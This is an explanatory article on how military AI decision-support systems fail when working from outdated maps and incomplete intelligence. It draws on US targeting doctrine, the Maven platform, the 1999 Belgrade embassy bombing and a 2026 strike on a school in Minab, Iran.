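# Military AI working from outdated maps and incomplete intelligence: how it fails and what reduces the failures

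## How military AI systems use maps and intelligence, and how these go out of date

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles and buildings in satellite images, estimate where people are, rank possible targets and suggest courses of action to commanders. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend options but leave the decision to a person. All of it depends on information collected earlier, such as maps, database entries, images, intercepted signals and written reports. In wartime that information goes out of date quickly and often has gaps. The software usually returns an answer even when its information is outdated or incomplete, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong.

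A correct algorithm can give a wrong output when its data is outdated or incomplete. A program that measures the distance from a planned strike to the nearest school will give the wrong distance if that school is missing from its map. Testing the code will not reveal the error, because the error is in the data. Older databases and rule-based weapons fail in the same way, even without machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them). Newer AI systems often draw on the same databases.

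### From a satellite image to a strike order

The United States publishes much of its targeting procedure, so it makes a good example. Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound. Analysts compare the picture with other reporting, conclude that the compound is a barracks and enter its name, coordinates and function in the target database, the official store of records on foreign military sites. Staff use these records to develop strike targets. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, this database is the Modernized Integrated Database, which covers installations worldwide and copies its contents between hundreds of nodes on separate networks.

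Machine learning can be used at the very start. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping for the US military, runs computer-vision models that it says automatically detect and identify objects in still images and video. According to an interview in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, people have to train the models before the agency runs newly collected imagery through them. Each resulting detection is only a marked object with a label such as "vehicle". Analysts use several kinds of evidence to conclude that a compound houses a particular unit.

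Targeting staff next open an electronic folder on the compound and propose it as a target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the command then sends the folder to several intelligence agencies for vetting, a check of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. Each agency votes, within its own field of intelligence, on whether the compound has its recorded function. The agencies normally get ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours if the command can justify the hurry. The next step is validation, in which an authorised officer, with a lawyer's advice, decides whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. People carry out both steps under these standards. Validation depends on vetting, because a lawyer who approves a strike on a barracks relies on others to have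 established the building's use.

In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders skip vetting. They recommend it mainly for sites with a high risk of mistaken identity or mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. Their 2016 standards had warned that skipping it "may significantly increase the commander's operational risk". Rationing scarce analysts makes sense, but it means that somebody has to suspect a record before anybody checks it, and an old record of an ordinary barracks gives little cause for suspicion.

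Staff also compare targets with the no-strike list, a list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and embassies.

The name Maven refers to both Project Maven, a US programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users, and Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that combines military data and helps staff develop targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the platform from 179 data sources in 2024. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven generates possible targets by cross-referencing military databases with open sources, then matches weapons to them and assesses the damage after a strike. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter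 who wrote a book on the project, compared the display to "Google Earth for war" and described a map of white dots, each with coordinates, elevation and a friend-or-foe label.

The platform uses machine learning for several tasks. According to CSIS, vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, and users can compare them by time, distance and fuel. Large language models let staff ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Ranking aircraft for a strike on the compound does not establish whether the compound is still a barracks.

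A commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, and the staff issue orders assigning them to units. Defense One reports that US policy still requires people to select all targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised the same. Some reviews also involve a civilian-harm team, whose staff map civilian life around a proposed strike and suggest less harmful options.

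The value of human review depends partly on how much time reviewers have. The director of NGA said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). One person would have 3.6 seconds for each. A cell of twenty, the size CSIS give for an Army targeting team in exercises with Maven, would have 72 seconds per decision if each member handled separate cases. That is enough time to look at a picture but too little to find out who has used a building since 2015. The rate was an aim, and nobody has shown that units work that fast. CSIS argue that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the figures they give cover speed and staffing, not how often the underlying records were right.

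### Fixed and moving targets

The compound is a fixed target, so staff can prepare a folder on it years before a war. A missile launcher on a lorry may stay in one place for only an hour, so last week's coordinates for it are useless.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting by timing into deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets, and dynamic targeting, which handles targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Fixed sites are mostly deliberate targets and moving ones mostly dynamic, but staff may have to handle a newly discovered bunker at once. For a dynamic target, staff find the object, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before a strike than about a planned one.

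Image recognition plays a larger role here. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes algorithms that search optical and radar satellite images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. After each satellite pass, the whole staff can see the detections in Maven. An attack can follow detection very quickly. Manson told Democracy Now! about a case in Ukraine in which American analysts identified what they took to be a Russian mobile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes after the Americans told them.

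The typical danger with a fixed site is that even a careful identification may be years old. Information about a moving target is fresh, but it may come from only a few images, and there may have been no time to find out what else is nearby.

### Three faults in the information

An outdated record is a database or map entry that was once correct but no longer matches the place. A car's navigation system with last year's map will give the driver the best route to a petrol station that has since closed. The military equivalent is a record that still lists a barracks where there is now a school. According to Defense One's account of the preliminary US investigation, the school in Minab, Iran, that an American missile hit in 2026 had once been a barracks. One remedy is change detection, which compares images of a place from different dates. It can pick up a new wall or a playground, but a change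 of use inside an unaltered building may not be visible from above.

Missing information is a separate fault, because a file can be incomplete even when everything in it is true and current. If the allergies line on a hospital form is blank, a doctor may read it as "no allergies" when nobody asked the patient. A target folder can likewise describe a command post accurately and contain nothing about the families in the basement next door.

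The third fault lies in the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A phone app trained to identify plants from pictures of European gardens will make mistakes in a tropical forest, even if the new photographs are sharp and complete. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give two military examples: a vision model trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in jungle, and a target recogniser that does well in clear weather may fail in fog. They point out that the usual US scale of technical maturity can miss this, since a prototype may pass a field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their argument is general and includes no measurements.

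### Why software rarely detects these faults

When soldiers leave a barracks for good, its database record stays the same until somebody looks at the place again and enters what they find. Meanwhile, the coordinates and the format of every field remain valid. The record may carry a date, but age alone doesn't show whether it is accurate, since a ten-year-old entry for a dam is probably still right and a two-month-old entry for a school may be wrong. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, each command sets a cut-off date for the intelligence behind its targets, and a target with older information comes off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. This periodic review is useful, but it cannot catch a building that changes hands the week after its last review.

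Gaps in map data are hard to detect because an unchecked area can look the same as an empty one. If a planner searches for protected sites within 500 metres of an aimpoint, the search returns an empty list whether surveyors checked the area and found none or nobody checked it. In both cases, the map shows no warning symbols. Designers can avoid this by storing "not surveyed" as a separate value, but someone has to enter that value too.

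A classifier, a model that assigns labels, can choose only among the labels its designers gave it. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one early case Microsoft found finer categories too difficult and settled for two, people and vehicles, though she added that the algorithms have since improved. Given an image of a donkey cart, such a model might produce a raw score of 1 for "person" and 3 for "vehicle". A common method turns these scores into shares by raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The results are about 2.7 for "person" and 20.1 for "vehicle", so the output is "vehicle, 88 percent". This figure means only that, to the model, the cart resembles a vehicle more than a person. Many detectors can also leave an object unmarked, in which case the cart does not appear on the screen.

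An 88 percent confidence score is trustworthy only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 88 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. A model that is well calibrated on desert images may not be in a forest, so distribution shift can make both the label and the confidence score wrong.

Abstention means that a system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when its evidence is too weak. A designer might send every detection with a confidence score below 80 percent to an analyst, but this depends on well-calibrated scores, and the donkey cart would not reach the analyst because its score was too high. Similarly, when people vet targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell an agency to vote "abstain" if it has no expertise on a target or no intelligence to check it with.

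That rule also offers some protection against shared error, in which several checks repeat a mistake because they all rely on the same wrong source. If four agencies agree after reading the same old report, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. Shared error can also affect the no-strike list, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff keep target lists and no-strike lists in the same national database. If the database still lists a school as a barracks, the school may also be missing from the no-strike list, in which case comparing the two lists would not reveal the error.

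The last safeguard is the human operator, but operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists this bias among the common objections to military decision-support systems. Browne and Bailey note that operators also make the opposite mistake and ignore sound advice, so telling them to distrust the machine is not much of a solution.

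### Why war makes the faults worse

Places switch between civilian and military use faster in war. Troops move into schools and hospitals, which can then lose their legal protection, while displaced families shelter in empty barracks. Because people flee, a population map from before the war may show a crowded district that is now deserted, and open fields where thousands now live in tents.

Opponents also try to make the information wrong by camouflaging equipment, moving it at night and setting out decoys. A good dummy launcher has the right outline to deceive the classifier, which will give it a high confidence score. Concealment also causes distribution shift, because enemy equipment under nets and mud may look little like the clean examples in a training set.

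Data also go out of date when communications fail. Jamming and broken links delay reports, and a unit that loses its connection keeps working from its last copy of the database. On a map display, a position from six hours ago can look the same as one from six seconds ago unless the designers mark its age. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a similar risk in automated data feeds, using weather as an example. They warn that people who do not know a feed's weaknesses may base decisions on "inaccurate or expired information", and advise asking a specialist whether the data suit the purpose.

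Extra reconnaissance would help with most of this, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also observe that demand for it has generally exceeded supply. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to CSIS. At the standard batch size of about twenty, vetting that many targets again would take about fifty batches. Staff can do much of this work before a war starts. Once it has started, they need the same drones and analysts both to recheck old compounds and to search for launchers that may be gone within the hour.

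## The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade: old maps and checks that shared the error

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying. It also injured 20 staff according to *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the explanation American diplomat Thomas Pickering delivered in Beijing, or 21 according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*.

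The aircraft and bombs worked as designed. The planners had sent the crew to the embassy because they believed it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-buying agency. AI played no part, which makes the case a simple example of how several checks can share one error.

Two officials explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee in July 1999. CIA director George Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, said that the CIA had used a badly flawed method to locate the target, that no military or intelligence database had the embassy's correct location, and that the reviewers caught neither mistake. Deputy defence secretary John Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, described how the target had passed through the Pentagon's own procedures.

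Beijing rejected the explanation. The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken alleged that NATO had hit the embassy deliberately, which Britain denied (The Irish Times, *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*). A later New York Times investigation, quoted in In These Times (2000), found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate. Salon (2000) reported that William Arkin, a military analyst and strong critic of the air campaign, thought it was an accident.

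### From a street address to a set of coordinates

The air campaign lasted longer than its planners had hoped, and commanders wanted more targets. CIA officers proposed the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav forces. The agency normally advised on which kinds of target mattered most and left the coordinates to others. According to George Tenet, then the CIA's director, this was the only target the agency nominated in the war, and it had no written procedures for nominating targets.

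The officers had the directorate's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in the district of New Belgrade, but they needed coordinates for a satellite-guided bomb. In mid-April they consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the directorate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) adds that the 1997 map had no street numbers. That map showed an unlabeled building at the Chinese embassy's actual site and still placed the embassy in Old Belgrade, which the Chinese had left in 1996. The 1996 map did not mark the embassy at either site, and the 1989 map predated the move.

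One officer then estimated the position of number 2 using intersection and resection, two land navigation methods that the US military teaches. In intersection, a soldier locates a distant object, such as a tower, by taking compass bearings on it from two known points and finding where the two lines cross on the map. The officer adapted this idea to house numbers.

Pickering said the officer began with three buildings that were easy to identify, the Hyatt and Intercontinental hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, each about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to the boulevard and carried their street numbers over to it. For example, if a hotel was number 10 on its own street, this method put number 10 on the boulevard where the line from the hotel met it, and number 2 a few plots further along.

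This works only if parallel streets start their numbering at the same level, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides and continue the sequence when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade. The estimated location was the unlabelled building, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

An estimate like this can be useful if everyone knows it is an estimate. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The target folder that went to the military contained no warning about the location, so the next reviewers treated the location as established. Tenet concluded that anyone proposing a target in a city should state how sure they are of its position and what evidence they have.

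### Why the databases had the old address

The databases placed the embassy at its former address, about four miles away. In a message to staff a week after the bombing, the CIA (1999) said the correct location was missing from the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, US European Command and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the predecessor of NGA.

Pickering acknowledged that the embassy's new address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and that many American officials knew where the embassy was. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but the report was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into a database.

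Tenet explained that intelligence staff built the databases to catalogue targets, so they gave embassies little attention. Managers often cut database work first when money was short, and the staff who did it got little credit. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that in March 1999, two months before the bombing, Tenet had already used a secret strategy paper to call for databases that were kept accurate all the time, instead of being updated in a rush once a crisis began.

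Committee members disagreed with Tenet about how much attention Yugoslavia had received. Some had heard from one of the responsible agencies that the country had been a low priority until shortly before the war. Tenet strongly denied this, but he accepted that the databases might not have received the same priority as other intelligence work on the region.

He also thought the public had made too much of the 1997 map, since any city map is out of date the day after it is published. This is only partly convincing, because a correct label on that building would probably have stopped the officer at once. But a new map made from the same database would have had the same mistake.

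### Why the later checks passed the target

In late April the proposal reached military staffs in Europe and the United States. At European Command, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those a NIMA analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this process circular. It could catch a mistyped number but not a mistake about which building housed the directorate.

Staff also searched for protected places near the aimpoint, which in effect meant checking the no-strike list for entries at or near those coordinates. The list placed the Chinese embassy four miles away, so the search did not return it. If the list had included the correct address, the same search would have found the embassy at the aimpoint.

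According to Pickering, the United States had not built the target database and the no-strike list independently, and the embassy's old address had been copied from one to the other. The second check therefore added little to the first. Checking a Belgrade phone book might have exposed the mistake.

The old address misled an intelligence official even after the attack. He recalled in the U.S. Department of Defense briefing that when he looked through that night's targets, he thought the one closest to the Chinese embassy was the defence ministry in Old Belgrade.

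Satellite images were a separate source, but they did not expose the mistake either. Analysts saw a block of five or six storeys, a lower building like a warehouse and a fence, which suited the headquarters of a supply directorate. They saw no flags or seals. In *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs disputed that the building was so hard to recognise, arguing that the embassy had unmistakable symbols and looked nothing like the directorate. The difference in appearance would have helped only an analyst who knew what the real directorate looked like, and the maps didn't show where it was.

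The reviewers were careful with the facts they had. Hamre, questioned alongside Tenet, said that planners had noticed a sports facility near the target and chosen to attack at midnight so that nobody would be using it. They also considered whether the directorate was a lawful and useful target, and it was. But officers at the approval stage did not normally question a target's coordinates. Hamre believed they would have questioned these if the folder had described the officer's method.

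Several national intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington, but the CIA sent this one to the Pentagon and European Command at the same time, and the wider review in Washington did not happen. When the folder came back from Europe, it looked complete. Tenet said everybody assumed that somebody else would check the location.

### The officer who doubted the target

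Only one person came close to finding the mistake, and he relied on memory. *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes him as a mid-level officer on loan to the CIA from another agency, with no role in choosing targets. He heard of the proposal by chance and remembered seeing information, a few years earlier, that placed the directorate a block away.

According to the timeline Tenet gave the committee, the officer telephoned the headquarters in Naples on 4 May and told the person responsible for the target that the location seemed wrong and that he was trying to settle the matter. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he did not pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May. He did not yet know that the building was on the list for bombing.

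He learned this when he returned to his office on the afternoon of 7 May. He could not reach his first contact in Naples, and another officer there told him that the aircraft was already on its way. Accounts of that call differ. The staff in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. He did not know it was an embassy either, so he never suggested that it was.

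Headquarters staff had the authority to stop a strike, and Hamre, in the same session as Tenet, said they had used it several times during the campaign. On 7 May nobody thought they had heard a reason to stop the strike, and nobody raised the question with senior managers. The CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) shows that in October an internal board was still asking why one officer, whose name is redacted, had not told his supervisor that day that the building might be the wrong one.

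The officer's doubt was valuable because it came from outside the databases, but he had heard of the target only by luck. Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing with Tenet that stopping the bombers at the last minute would not have shown that the system worked.

### Penalties and corrections

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and punished six others, including a senior official and four managers (Carter, 2000, *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*). Tenet commended the officer who had raised the alarm. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total number of officers sanctioned at eight. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men said it was unjust to blame individuals for the fault of a system (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*). Another CIA employee later sued, claiming that his boss could have prevented the bombing by asking people who knew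 Belgrade firsthand (Associated Press, *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*). The United States agreed to pay China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damaged building.

Several corrections concerned the records. Tenet announced a rapid procedure for urgent database updates and a rule requiring government agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moves or opens. In future wars, the United States would also ask other governments to help locate their buildings. Pickering said new maps of Belgrade now marked diplomatic sites and other protected places.

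Up-to-date embassy records would have prevented this bombing, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy, which belongs on a no-strike list. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block, even a perfect list would not have exposed the mistake. To address the original mistake, Hamre proposed recording in each target folder how the analyst had found the location. He wanted stricter standards for offices in cities than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise in a photograph. Tenet went further and said that people who had worked in a city must look at the image of each target there and sign off on what the building is. This is the most independent of the proposed checks because it relies on what people have seen for themselves.

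Neither man could yet show that the new procedures worked. Hamre said that the old ones had located 99.9 percent of targets correctly, and that the embassy bombing was the only misidentification during target development among some 900 targets struck. But he had not yet established the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage. The 99.9 percent figure is also weak evidence that the no-strike list was up to date, because an outdated entry can go unnoticed until somebody attacks the place.

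The sign-off rule also had a practical limit. Hamre recalled that the United States had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War. In a war of that size, he said, it would be much harder to have someone with local knowledge look at every target, and the military would have to decide which ones to check this way. But he and Tenet agreed that people with local knowledge should help compile the no-strike list.

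## The 2026 strike on the school in Minab: an old database record in an AI-supported campaign

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once been part of the base. US targeting data still listed the building as a military site.

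As in Belgrade, the weapons seem to have gone where the planners sent them. But by 2026 US Central Command was planning its strikes with Maven, so people have argued about whether AI caused the mistake, made it more likely or had nothing to do with it.

Commercial satellite images, which anyone can check, show how the site changed from 2013 onwards. But nearly everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

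### The strike and the number of dead

The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A satellite image from about fifteen minutes earlier shows no damage. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons at the school both died, remembered a later time. He told the Post that somebody had phoned to ask parents to collect their children, and that he was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit, some time after 11:20.

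Sources disagree about the number of missiles. Military Times mentions one. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, counts two, based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three. Karyanipak heard three or four explosions. Missiles were also hitting the base next door around then, so witnesses may have counted some of those.

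A long gap between the missiles would have given the Americans a chance to look at the damage and stop. According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first hit and called their parents, and the second missile then struck that room. But Karyanipak's phone call came before the first hit, and he remembered only five or ten seconds between the first blast and the next two. If he is right, nobody had time to reassess after the first hit.

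The death toll is also uncertain. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Amnesty International gives the same total and number of children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and in March Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. Military Times gives 168 as the total number of people killed, so someone may have confused the two counts.

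President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had attributed the strike to the United States, the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

### What satellite images show from 2013 to 2018

In 2013 the future school and the naval base were still one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times and Amnesty International both place the separation between those two years. The Post, which had outside experts look at the images, found that a wall had closed the school off since 2015 and that workers had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. Bloomberg says only that the work appears to have been complete by 2017.

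These dates are compatible. A satellite image shows what stood on the ground on one day, so a wall that is missing from one image and present in the next could have been built on any day in between. Analysts with more images can give a narrower range.

The images also give plenty of evidence of the new use. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had gone, that it had three public entrances, and that a sports field had been painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An image from 2018 shows the bright walls, a football pitch, play markings and the lines where pupils stand for assembly. In 2022 more walls went up around another building, which is now a medical clinic.

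Minab was an easy case for change detection. Comparing a picture from 2013 with one from 2018 would have shown a new boundary, new doors and a playground.

The pictures cannot show when lessons began. Officials told The New York Times in March that the building had not always been a school and that they did not know exactly when it became one. But Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings. These sources were independent of any military database, as the Belgrade phone book was in 1999.

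### The 2019 note and the military record

According to officials cited by Bloomberg, at least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. That database depended heavily on analysts entering changes by hand, so the note did not reach the records staff used to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg story, adds that people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry.

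Accounts of the note's wording vary. Bloomberg describes remarks about modifications to the site, while The Decoder's headline says the note identified a school. Any mention of a school should have taken the building off the target list at once, whereas a change such as a new wall would have called for another look. Without the note's text, it's hard to know how serious a warning the military had on file.

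The Decoder, citing The New York Times, also says the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, the year of the note and a year after the painted walls and playground were plainly visible. If the figure is correct, the imagery's age alone can't explain the mistake, because anyone checking it for a school should have seen one. Either nobody examined the imagery, or those who did were checking something else, such as the building's position.

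Other parts of the file were apparently older. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including data on the IRGC site beside the school, was more than ten years old. A file with data that old can also contain newer imagery, such as a 2019 photograph alongside a 2014 description.

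It is unclear how the record described the building. One person told the Post that the building was an approved target identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether the Americans had confused the two buildings. According to The New York Times, the "target coding" from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, labelled the school building itself as a military target, and officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates. The later accounts from inside the inquiry agree that the site still had its old military classification.

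### How the school became a first-day target

American planners had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but it is not known whether the school was one of them. Israeli intelligence supplied many of the targets for the joint campaign. Israel denies any connection with the strike on the school, and nobody has established whether its intelligence contributed to the school's selection.

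Once a site was in the database, it could go unexamined for a long time. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official says specialists designate a building years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but nobody necessarily reviews the entry again until commanders consider a strike. The review just before the war was therefore the main chance to catch any change to a site since it was last examined.

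That review was rushed. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to settle the targets. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list because it could disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

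Before Maven, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the inquiry said much of this work now took several minutes. The work includes judging how well each target serves the aims of an operation, which is separate from vetting. There is no comparable figure for vetting.

Vetting was optional, and it isn't clear whether the school went through it. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether that review included vetting. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Three people who know the procedures told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

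CNN's sources went further, saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old information and that senior commanders disregarded them. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to a later CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. Common Dreams also relays CNN's account that the commanders had received the warnings before approving the strikes. Several outlets repeated these claims, but all of them rely on CNN and its three sources, so the repetition adds no evidence.

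According to the same CNN reporting, analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. This order made some military sense, but the school's record was among those they had not updated when the war began.

Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have discovered the mistake, and any commander or targeting officer who read the same label would have repeated it. The civilian-harm team, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut from ten people to one at Central Command, did not review the site.

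### What Maven and Claude did

While the war was being prepared, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and produced precise coordinates, according to the Post's sources in The Philadelphia Inquirer. This describes the campaign as a whole. The New York Times says that officers created the coordinates for the school from the DIA's data, but it doesn't say which software they used.

A program might "suggest" a target by finding an unfamiliar building in new images and proposing it as a military site, or by selecting sites that suit a particular plan from thousands that analysts have already classified. Bloomberg's description of Minab fits the second meaning, because the site was labelled as military before it entered Maven. There is no published evidence that image-recognition software mistook the school for a base. Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly uses AI to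 identify unknown or moving targets, which also suggests that Maven did not produce the original label.

Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's large language model, and reports differ widely on what it does. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Albergotti says it quickly scans and summarises documents. According to Military Times, it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, also cite reports that another model, xAI's Grok, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

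Some of this variation may come from reporters attributing the whole platform's output to whichever model they were writing about. If Claude only summarised documents, an accurate summary of the Minab school's file would have repeated that the building was military. If it ranked targets, it could have moved the school up the list without checking whether the label was true. None of these reports connects Claude or Grok specifically to the school. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

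Whether Maven could have flagged the contradiction would depend largely on whether it had access to the tool that contained the analyst's 2019 note. That tool could in principle have been one of Maven's data sources even though it had no connection to the target database. If Maven had access, both the note and the old label were in its data, and it could have shown the contradiction to somebody. If it didn't, even a very good program for finding inconsistencies would have had only the old label, unless it also searched current images or the internet.

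It is also unclear whether the screen showed the age of the record, and whether a person or a program gave the site its priority. In March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times reported on their letter.

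### Staff who expected Maven to warn them

Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

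A mistaken expectation of this kind is dangerous because it leads people to take the absence of a warning as reassurance. A targeting officer who thought Maven checked the age of its records could reasonably move on from the Minab entry after seeing no warning.

Two people who know Palantir's contracts confirmed to Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir employees work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so officers could presumably have asked them what it checked. This resembles the Belgrade case, where each office assumed another had verified the location.

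If CNN's report is right that the target-development platform already had alerts about old information, at least one system did warn its users, and commanders overrode it. Aydogan doesn't say whether this platform was Maven. If it was a different program, staff who worked only in Maven might never have seen the alerts. If it was Maven, staff were partly right about what it could do, and the problem was that a commander in a hurry could dismiss the warning.

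These two possibilities call for different remedies. In the first case, the warning needs to stay attached to the record in every program that uses it. In the second, another warning would help little unless it also stopped the target from going forward until somebody had checked it. On paper, the cut-off dates in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards already did this. CNN's account suggests that commanders did not apply such a rule strictly in February 2026, and that one reason may have been the age of the records. Many were so old that strict enforcement would have removed a large share of the first day's targets.

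### Was it human error?

Soon after the strike, former military officials told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. They thought analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials who knew about the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that they had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were responsible, but thought an ordinary human error more likely.

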